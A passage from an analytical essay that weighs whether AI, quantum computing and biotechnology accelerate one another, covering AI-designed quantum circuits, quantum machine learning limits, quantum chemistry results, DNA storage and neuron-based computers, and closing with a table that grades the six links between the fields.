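Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) gave Claude eight design problems in October. Claude beat the best published designs on both qubits and gates in seven of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. The improvements ranged from 4.1-fold to more than 9,100-fold, measured by qubits multiplied by gates. This wide range probably reflects the earlier designs as much as Claude's ability, because researchers had optimised some circuits for years and barely touched others.

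The size of an improvement also depends on the baseline. One of Claude's elliptic-curve circuits uses 17 times fewer gates than an earlier design and only 12 percent more qubits. But Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* points out that this earlier design had sacrificed speed to save qubits, and that other designs already used fewer gates with many more qubits.

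Google DeepMind went beyond sampled tests and used formal proofs. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that wrote quantum programs and proved in Lean that the programs were correct and used the resources the agents claimed. The teams shared results through wikis and held conferences. They reduced the resources needed for one arithmetic routine by a factor of 290, and for three scientific simulations by factors of 11, 8 and 2.5. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) also certify every result exactly, and have an agent help build the checker before the search begins.

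People had been making rapid progress on such problems without AI. Anthropic notes that the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate one much-studied molecule fell from about 50 trillion in 2017 to 340 million in 2025, or by a factor of 4.4 a year. At that pace, people would have taken between seven and nineteen months to match DeepMind's gains on the three simulations. The comparison is rough because the problems differ, but it makes the gains look valuable rather than revolutionary. The effort involved has changed more. Claude found one of its new designs in a single run of 53 hours, while researchers working by hand often spend months on one routine.

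In November, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied AI to the RSA yardstick itself. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, they used a language model to redesign Gidney's circuit, cutting the number of Toffoli gates by up to 78.6 percent. The largest saving comes from sharing table lookups. Gidney's method splits the calculation into parts, one for each of roughly 20,000 small primes, and looks up values separately for each, while the new design shares each lookup among up to 24 primes.

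Li and colleagues also compare their circuit with one that Sharma and Lau published around the same time, which shares lookups among up to eight primes. The number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates is about 8.0 trillion for Gidney's best design, 4.6 trillion for Sharma and Lau's circuit and 2.4 trillion for Li and colleagues' circuit. Their circuit therefore improves on Gidney's design by a factor of 3.3, but on Sharma and Lau's by a factor of only 1.9.

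The smallest possible machine hardly changed, going from 1,323 logical qubits to 1,306, so the new circuits mostly save time. Because they use 4.7 times fewer gates, engineers could also tolerate a logical error rate 4.7 times higher. At Willow's rate of improvement, this would reduce the code distance needed by about two steps, and at Helios's rate by less than one.

AI has done much to remove circuit design as a bottleneck for research, but the lack of large enough machines still keeps quantum computers from being useful today. Even after DeepMind's improvements, the largest of its three simulations needs 4,338 logical qubits, down from 5,650, according to CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs*.

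A few AI-designed efficiency gains do apply to existing hardware. Infleqtion says a discovery made with AI's help halved the number of physical gates in an important logical operation, according to Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026). Using fewer physical gates reduces errors, which are the main limit on quantum computers.

Most of these results reduce the resources needed to run existing algorithms. New algorithms could matter more, as Shor's did, because they would give quantum computers new problems to solve. Some areas have little room for improvement. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unsorted list in fundamentally fewer steps than Grover's algorithm from 1996, and DeepMind's agents improved a parallel version of that search by a factor of at most 1.4.

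### What would show that AI had raised the growth rate?

The RSA circuits provide a first hint of acceleration. The product of logical qubits and Toffoli gates fell from about 17 trillion in the 2019 design to 8 trillion in Gidney's 2025 design, or by a factor of 1.13 a year. It then fell to 2.4 trillion in 18 months, or by a factor of 2.2 a year. This is a clear break, and AI contributed to it. But it rests on one new design, part of the gain came from an idea that Sharma and Lau also had, and Gidney had been trying to save qubits rather than minimise this product.

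If AI has raised the growth rate, the product should fall by another factor of three by the middle of 2028, to about 0.7 trillion, and continue falling at that pace. If AI has instead found reductions that people had overlooked, the decline will level off. Leveling off seems more likely in the end, because a circuit needs some minimum number of operations, although nobody knows how close current designs are to that minimum.

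The most useful evidence on hardware would come from experiments that run AI and conventional methods on the same machine, as Lavasani and colleagues did with decoders. If an AI decoder reduced errors 12-fold per step and the best conventional decoder reduced them sixfold, the extra factor of two would be AI's contribution. Laboratories could test automatic tuning in the same way, by alternating weeks with and without it and counting the hours of useful calculation in each.

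A faster fall in physical error rates would be even stronger evidence, because everything else depends on them. In Lavasani and colleagues' simulation of Helios, two-qubit gates account for 43 percent of the error budget and stored qubits for 36 percent, the latter mostly from moving the atoms. AI would have to help engineers reduce these errors faster than before, across several generations of machines. Quantinuum plans to have its next major computer, Apollo, available by 2029. Delivering it on time would fit the pace the company already expects. A successor that arrived in half the usual time, with records of which design steps AI had shortened, would be much better evidence that AI had sped up the field.

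## What quantum computing and biotechnology give back

AI has sped up drug discovery and reduced the resources that quantum circuits need, but this help goes only one way. The three fields can amplify one another only if quantum computing and biotechnology also help AI, or at least each other.

### Speeding up machine learning with qubits

Most of the computation in AI is arithmetic on large grids of numbers, and a quantum computer can encode a large grid in very few qubits. Describing the state of n qubits takes 2^n numbers, so 40 qubits could in principle encode about a trillion values. Some quantum algorithms process all these values in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the grid's size, so a grid a thousand times larger needs just a little more work.

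The difficulty is getting data in and answers out. The values start in ordinary memory, and loading a trillion of them takes about a trillion operations, which cancels the speedup. Holevo's theorem limits what can be read from n qubits to n ordinary bits, so the 40 qubits that encode a trillion values yield at most 40 bits per measurement. Engineers have proposed a special quantum memory to speed up loading, but Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) note in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that the ordinary processors needed to run such a memory could often solve the whole problem themselves.

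The best-known quantum algorithm to lose its advantage was one for recommending products. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash presented it in March 2016. The data form a grid with a row for each of m customers and a column for each of n products. People's tastes fall into a fairly small number of patterns, k, so the algorithm can run in time proportional to log(mn) multiplied by some power of k. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), the best ordinary methods needed time that grew with a power of m and n, so the speedup was exponential.

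The algorithm assumed that the data were already in memory in a tree-shaped structure that lets a quantum computer load them quickly. In July 2018 Ewin Tang proved in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* that an ordinary computer can exploit the same structure. The computer picks entries at random, favouring the large ones, and needs only a modest sample to find a good recommendation. Like the quantum algorithm's running time, Tang's depends on log(mn) and a power of k. With 100 million customers and a million products, the logarithm is only about 47.

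Other researchers have since removed the exponential advantage from many similar algorithms in the same way. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) concludes that a smaller advantage remains. The number of steps an ordinary method needs can be up to the fourth power of the number a quantum computer needs, and no better ordinary method could close this gap. TheZremaining advantage could still be valuable. Suppose an AI chip carries out 10 billion operations in the time a quantum computer needs for one. On a problem that takes 1,000 quantum steps, the chip needs a trillion operations and finishes ten times sooner. On one that takes 10,000 quantum steps, the quantum computer finishes 100 times sooner, provided the data are already loaded.

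### Why quantum neural networks are hard to train

Another approach is to build a quantum version of a neural network, which is a circuit whose settings a training program improves step by step. To improve them, the program has to measure how the result changes when it adjusts a setting slightly. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) explains that in many circuits these changes shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows, a problem researchers call a barren plateau.

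If the change halves with each added qubit, it is about 10^−15 of its original size at 50 qubits. Random measurement error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a change that small would take around 10^30 runs. Some designs avoid the plateau and are easier to train, including quantum versions of image-recognition networks, but ordinary computers can often simulate them efficiently, so a quantum computer often isn't needed.

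### The strongest results so far

Quantum computers have a proven advantage on some learning problems. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes one that researchers built from the discrete logarithm, a problem that Shor's algorithm solves efficiently on a quantum computer but that no known method solves efficiently on an ordinary one. A quantum program can learn to classify the examples, while an ordinary program can do little better than guess. But the researchers designed the problem to have this property, and nobody knows whether real data ever resemble it.

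Experiments have also advanced. Tomašev and colleagues cite work from 2025 that proved and demonstrated an advantage for a trainable quantum model that generates data. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) reports an advantage at a size existing machines can reach.

Zhao and colleagues have the most important theoretical result because it concerns ordinary data and tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They proved that a small quantum computer can do these tasks with exponentially less memory than any classical computer that works on all the problems their proof covers. The quantum computer uses each example to turn its quantum state slightly, then discards the example, so it doesn't have to store the data. Over many examples, the turns add up to the operation the algorithm needs. Unlike most claims of quantum advantage, the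 proof doesn't rely on an unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

Using calculations on ordinary computers, they estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could analyse film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells as well as ordinary methods that use 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. Even a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which take up about 240 megabytes, far less than a phone's memory. The saving would matter only for much larger data sets.

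With larger data sets, time becomes the problem, because the quantum computer still has to process every example. An ordinary computer with enough memory needs a similar number of steps and performs each one much faster. At 1,000 examples a second, a quantum computer would take about 32 years to process a trillion examples. Zhao and colleagues think running many of the operations in parallel could shorten this considerably. Tomašev and colleagues, two of whom work at Google DeepMind and one at Google Quantum AI, imagine a module of fewer than 300 logical qubits that records everything a language model ever reads, although users could ask it only a limited number of questions.

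Quantum computing has therefore not changed AI's rate of progress. The gains in AI have come from cheaper chips, larger budgets and better training methods, none of which required a quantum computer.

### Why molecules suit a quantum computer

Chemistry avoids the loading problem because a short description of a molecule is enough to start a very large calculation. A molecule's behavior depends on how its electrons share the available orbitals, the regions they can occupy. If 36 electrons share 35 orbitals, there are about 2 × 10^19 possible arrangements, and the true state is a mixture of them. A classical computer would need more than 160 million terabytes to store one number for each arrangement, while a quantum computer could represent the mixture with 70 qubits, two for each orbital.

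Chemists using ordinary computers avoid this problem by leaving out arrangements that contribute little. The results are often good, but drug design needs high accuracy. Chemists usually aim for an error of at most 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy. At body temperature, an error of that size in the energy that holds a drug to its target changes the predicted binding strength about fivefold. The most popular fast method, density functional theory, can have larger errors and suggest drugs that won't bind or overlook ones that would.

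### What quantum computers have calculated

In May 2026, IBM (2026) announced the largest known simulation of biological molecules using quantum hardware, done with the Cleveland Clinic and the Japanese research institute RIKEN. It modeled proteins in water, with small molecules attached as a drug would be. The larger of the two systems had 12,635 atoms, about 40 times as many as the same approach had handled six months earlier.

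The 12,635 atoms were simulated in fragments rather than all at once on a quantum computer. *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing* (Merz, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary computers divided each system into thousands of fragments, each centred on one atom. For the more difficult fragments, quantum processors generated candidates for the important arrangements of electrons, and supercomputers used these to calculate the energies. The largest fragment run on a quantum processor had 45 orbitals, compared with 33 in the previous record. The quantum part of the problem therefore grew by about a third, and better ways of dividing the molecule accounted for the rest of the 40-fold increase.

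Merz and colleagues calculated how strongly each small molecule binds to its protein, once with the quantum processors and once with a standard method that needs only ordinary computers. A negative binding energy means the molecule and protein stick together, as they do in reality.

| Protein and calculation | Ordinary method (kcal/mol) | With quantum processors (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Trypsin, basic version | +28.5 | +35.9 |
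| Trypsin, corrected for electric charge | −130.6 | −131.3 |
| Lysozyme, basic version | +10.5 | +9.3 |
| Lysozyme, more detailed orbitals | −17.3 | −21.1 |

Both methods first predicted that the molecules would not bind, and both predicted binding after the same improvements. For trypsin, the correction changed the result by about 160 kcal/mol, while replacing the ordinary method with the quantum one changed it by about 7 kcal/mol without the correction and by less than 1 with it. The remaining errors come mostly from parts of the calculation that the quantum processors don't handle.

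Merz and colleagues don't claim a quantum advantage. On three fragments they examined closely, a conventional method, density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), found the most accurate energies, though it took longer. The quantum approach was faster partly because of new GPU software, which could also speed up conventional methods.

Another team has since used a quantum computer in a simulation of more than a million atoms. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, calls it "not quite a quantum triumph yet".

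### How large a machine would be useful

More reliable chemistry calculations will need logical qubits and an algorithm called phase estimation, which calculates a molecule's energy to a chosen accuracy. Researchers usually test it on the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that helps bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. *Quantum computational chemistry* (2018) estimated that producing the Toffoli gates for such a calculation would take the equivalent of about a million physical qubits working for two months. For the smaller of the cofactor's two standard models, *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that the calculation would take 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours.

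This estimate assumes cat qubits, as one of the low estimates for breaking encryption does. It also omits the computation needed to prepare a good starting guess, as such estimates usually do. *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (2026) examines how much computation this takes. The more closely the guess resembles the true state, the more likely phase estimation is to find the right energy. At a probability of 1 percent, the calculation would need about 100 attempts, and its running time would grow from 23.6 hours to more than three months.

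The FeMo-cofactor matters more for fertiliser than for medicine, where a more relevant target is cytochrome P450, a family of enzymes that break down many drugs in the body. *Reliably assessing the electronic structure of cytochrome P450 on today's classical computers* (2022) compared the computing resources needed to model it on ordinary and quantum computers. Drug designers could use such a model to predict how long a medicine will last in the body.

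Predicting whether a drug binds is harder still. The drug, the protein and the water around them keep moving, so chemists have to average the energy over many positions. If 1,000 positions were enough and each took 23.6 hours, one machine would need 2.7 years for a single drug. *Fullqubit alchemist* (2025), which has a co-author at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, proposes simulating the motion and doing the averaging inside the quantum computer. That would avoid thousands of separate calculations but require a far more capable machine than any that exists.

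Quantum computers have not made drug discovery faster. The drug company Amgen has invested in quantum computing, but Alan Russell, a vice president there, is still asking when it will become valuable for this work, according to Fierce Biotech's *Can it actually deliver?* (2026).

### Ordinary computers as rivals

Quantum computers also have to beat conventional methods that keep improving. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (January 2026), Zhai, Li and colleagues solved the larger standard model of the FeMo-cofactor without a quantum computer, which many people had assumed was impossible.

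The cofactor was difficult because its electrons have many plausible arrangements. Zhai and colleagues realised that most of these are simple on their own, and that the hard part is finding the one with the lowest energy. They started with 78,750 candidates, eliminated most of them with quick calculations and used more demanding ones on the few that remained. Two independent methods then gave nearly the same energy.

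The final figure relies on extrapolation, so it is less certain than a direct calculation. Zhai and colleagues estimate that the main calculations would take under a minute on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, if it ran at full efficiency. A version with much less extrapolation would take about 23 hours, compared with 8.6 hours in a recent estimate for a future quantum computer. The quantum computer could still be faster, but by less than a factor of three. As with Tang's algorithm, researchers trying to understand a quantum advantage ended up greatly reducing it.

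AI could further reduce the need for quantum computers. Chemists train neural networks on the results of conventional quantum chemistry calculations, and the networks can estimate the energy of a new molecule in a fraction of a second. In 2025 Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million such results that took about six billion processor-hours to calculate. A drug company that can screen millions of molecules this way may have little reason to wait for a quantum computer that takes a day per molecule.

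But a network generally can't be more accurate than the data it learned from, and most of these data come from density functional theory. This gives proponents of quantum computing their best reply. Tomašev and colleagues argue that quantum computers could calculate the examples that conventional methods get wrong, and that AI models could learn from them. They suspect this will be the first practical way quantum computing helps AI. Theory supports the idea, because researchers have proved that for some quantum problems, a modest amount of training data lets an ordinary computer easily do a calculation that would otherwise be very hard. *How to use quantum computers for biomolecular free energies* (2025) proposes a similar division of work, in which very accurate calculations cover a small part of a drug and its target, and machine learning extends them to the whole.

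At 23.6 hours for each energy, one quantum computer would produce about 370 examples a year. These could be very valuable if the networks fail on only a few kinds of molecule, such as those with several metal atoms, but they couldn't replace a general training set of 100 million. Zhai and colleagues suggest training AI on accurate results like theirs, so quantum computers would also have to compete with conventional ones as a source of data. The data would improve AI models of molecules, but a better model of an iron cluster doesn't make a language model better at designing chips or writing software. This loop would therefore do little to speed up AI in general.

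### Storing data in DNA

Biotechnology could help AI by providing new hardware, and DNA is the oldest candidate. DNA has four bases, so each can stand for two bits. To store a file, a machine builds DNA with the right sequence of bases, and a sequencing machine reads it back. In *DNA Data Storage* (Blocks and Files, 2026), Philipp Antkowiak, a consultant who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, writes that DNA can last for centuries and that a cubic centimetre could hold hundreds of millions of gigabytes.

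The obstacle is the cost of writing data to DNA, about $100 per megabyte. At that price, storing one terabyte would cost $100 million, more than 2.5 million times as much as on magnetic tape. Antkowiak writes that if the cost fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, DNA would be only two or three times as expensive as tape, but by the article's own figures it would still be at least 250 times as expensive. If the cost fell as fast as that of synthetic genes did between 2000 and 2017, about 1.3-fold a year, DNA would take 56 years to match today's price of tape.

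Progress in biotechnology may not help DNA data storage much, because methods that suit one are often wrong for the other. Biologists need long DNA strands without mistakes, while data storage can use short strands and correct the errors.

Microsoft has stopped working on DNA storage. TechRadar's *Biomemory acquires Catalog to accelerate its DNA data storage roadmap* quotes Microsoft's Richard Black as saying the technology was "just not meeting the orders of magnitude gain" the company had expected. The French company Biomemory disagrees and expects its equipment to be in data centres at scale around 2030. Even then, DNA storage would be of little use for training AI, because reading a file takes hours or days and AI chips need new data constantly. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Biomemory's Catalog buy speeds DNA data storage development* doubts that many companies want to keep data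 for centuries, since old data can become a legal liability.

### Computing with living neurons

The Australian company Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a computer in which human neurons grow on a silicon chip. The chip sends the cells electrical signals that represent, for example, the scene in a video game, and reads their responses as moves. The cells adapt to the feedback. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* reports that the cells have played the shooting game *Doom* and can live for up to six months.

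In August 2026 the company and its partners showed a rack of 20 of these computers in Singapore. They promote the technology as a way to expand AI with far less electricity, since each unit draws only about 25 watts. But the announcement contained no energy figures (Stan, 2026, *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*), and the partners have not published benchmarks (IO+, 2026, *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled*). Without a measure of the work each unit does, its low power draw does not show that it would use less electricity than an AI server for the same task.

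The technology is still far less energy-efficient than the brain. A human brain runs about 86 billion neurons on roughly 20 watts. A CL1 uses slightly more power for 200,000 to 800,000 neurons, depending on the report, so it needs at least 100,000 times as much power per neuron. Most of that power presumably goes to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive. Larger units might spread this power over more neurons, but nobody has shown that such units can do work that AI developers need.

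### Biological data and ideas from the brain

Biology has helped AI most by supplying training data. AlphaFold depended on decades of laboratory work and on protein sequences that cheap sequencing had made plentiful. Scientists who use AlphaFold seem, in turn, to add more new structures to public databases, and developers can train the next model on them.

This is probably the best example of two of the fields amplifying each other, but the AI models that benefit are models of biology. The most capable general models learned mainly from text, code and problems with checkable answers, and would have improved at about the same rate without protein data.

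Ideas from neuroscience have had a wider effect. The first artificial neurons, in the 1940s, were simplified models of real ones. Studies of how cats see influenced the networks that later learned to recognise images, and theories of how animals learn from rewards contributed to reinforcement learning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came instead from engineers at Google trying to improve machine translation. The ideas from neuroscience were essential to AI, but they came from studying brains and behaviour, not from biotechnology, and they are decades old, so they can't explain why AI would be speeding up now.

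### What biotechnology offers quantum computing

Biotechnology contributes almost nothing to quantum computing. Engineers build quantum computers from superconducting circuits, trapped atoms, lasers and refrigerators, which advances in gene editing or cell culture don't improve. In 2025 researchers at the University of Chicago turned a fluorescent protein into a qubit, but they want to use it as a sensor inside living cells, not as part of a computer.

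Drug companies give quantum computing researchers money and problems to work on. Amgen took part in a $300 million investment in Quantinuum in 2023, and Boehringer Ingelheim has worked with Google's quantum researchers since 2021. This support depends on the expectation that quantum computers will eventually be useful for developing drugs. Venture capital firms put $3.8 billion into quantum companies in 2025, so the field doesn't rely on drug companies for funding.

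### The six links compared

The table grades all six links by their strongest evidence. "Measured effect" means someone has measured an improvement in the receiving field's own work. "Demonstration" means the idea has worked on real equipment but has not outperformed existing methods on a practical task. "Proposal" means no one has shown it working on real equipment.

AI has measured effects on both quantum computing and biotechnology. In the other direction, the only measured effect is on AI models of biology. In the earlier equations for two fields, the extra growth from a feedback loop depends on the product of the effects in each direction. Even a strong effect of AI on another field therefore barely adds to AI's own growth while that field has almost no effect on AI.

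| Link | Grade | Best result to date | Change in the receiving field's rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to biotechnology | Measured effect | Companies find drug candidates in less time | Faster discovery, but no clear rise in successful drugs |
| AI to quantum computing | Measured effect | Circuits that need far fewer operations | Faster circuit design, but no clear change in hardware |
| Quantum computing to AI | Demonstration | Advantages on specially built learning problems | None |
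| Quantum computing to biotechnology | Demonstration | Protein fragments simulated about as well as by conventional methods | None |
| Biotechnology to AI | Measured effect in models of biology, demonstration elsewhere | Experimental data that made AlphaFold possible | Large for models of proteins, none for AI in general |
| Biotechnology to quantum computing | Proposal | A protein qubit intended as a sensor | None |
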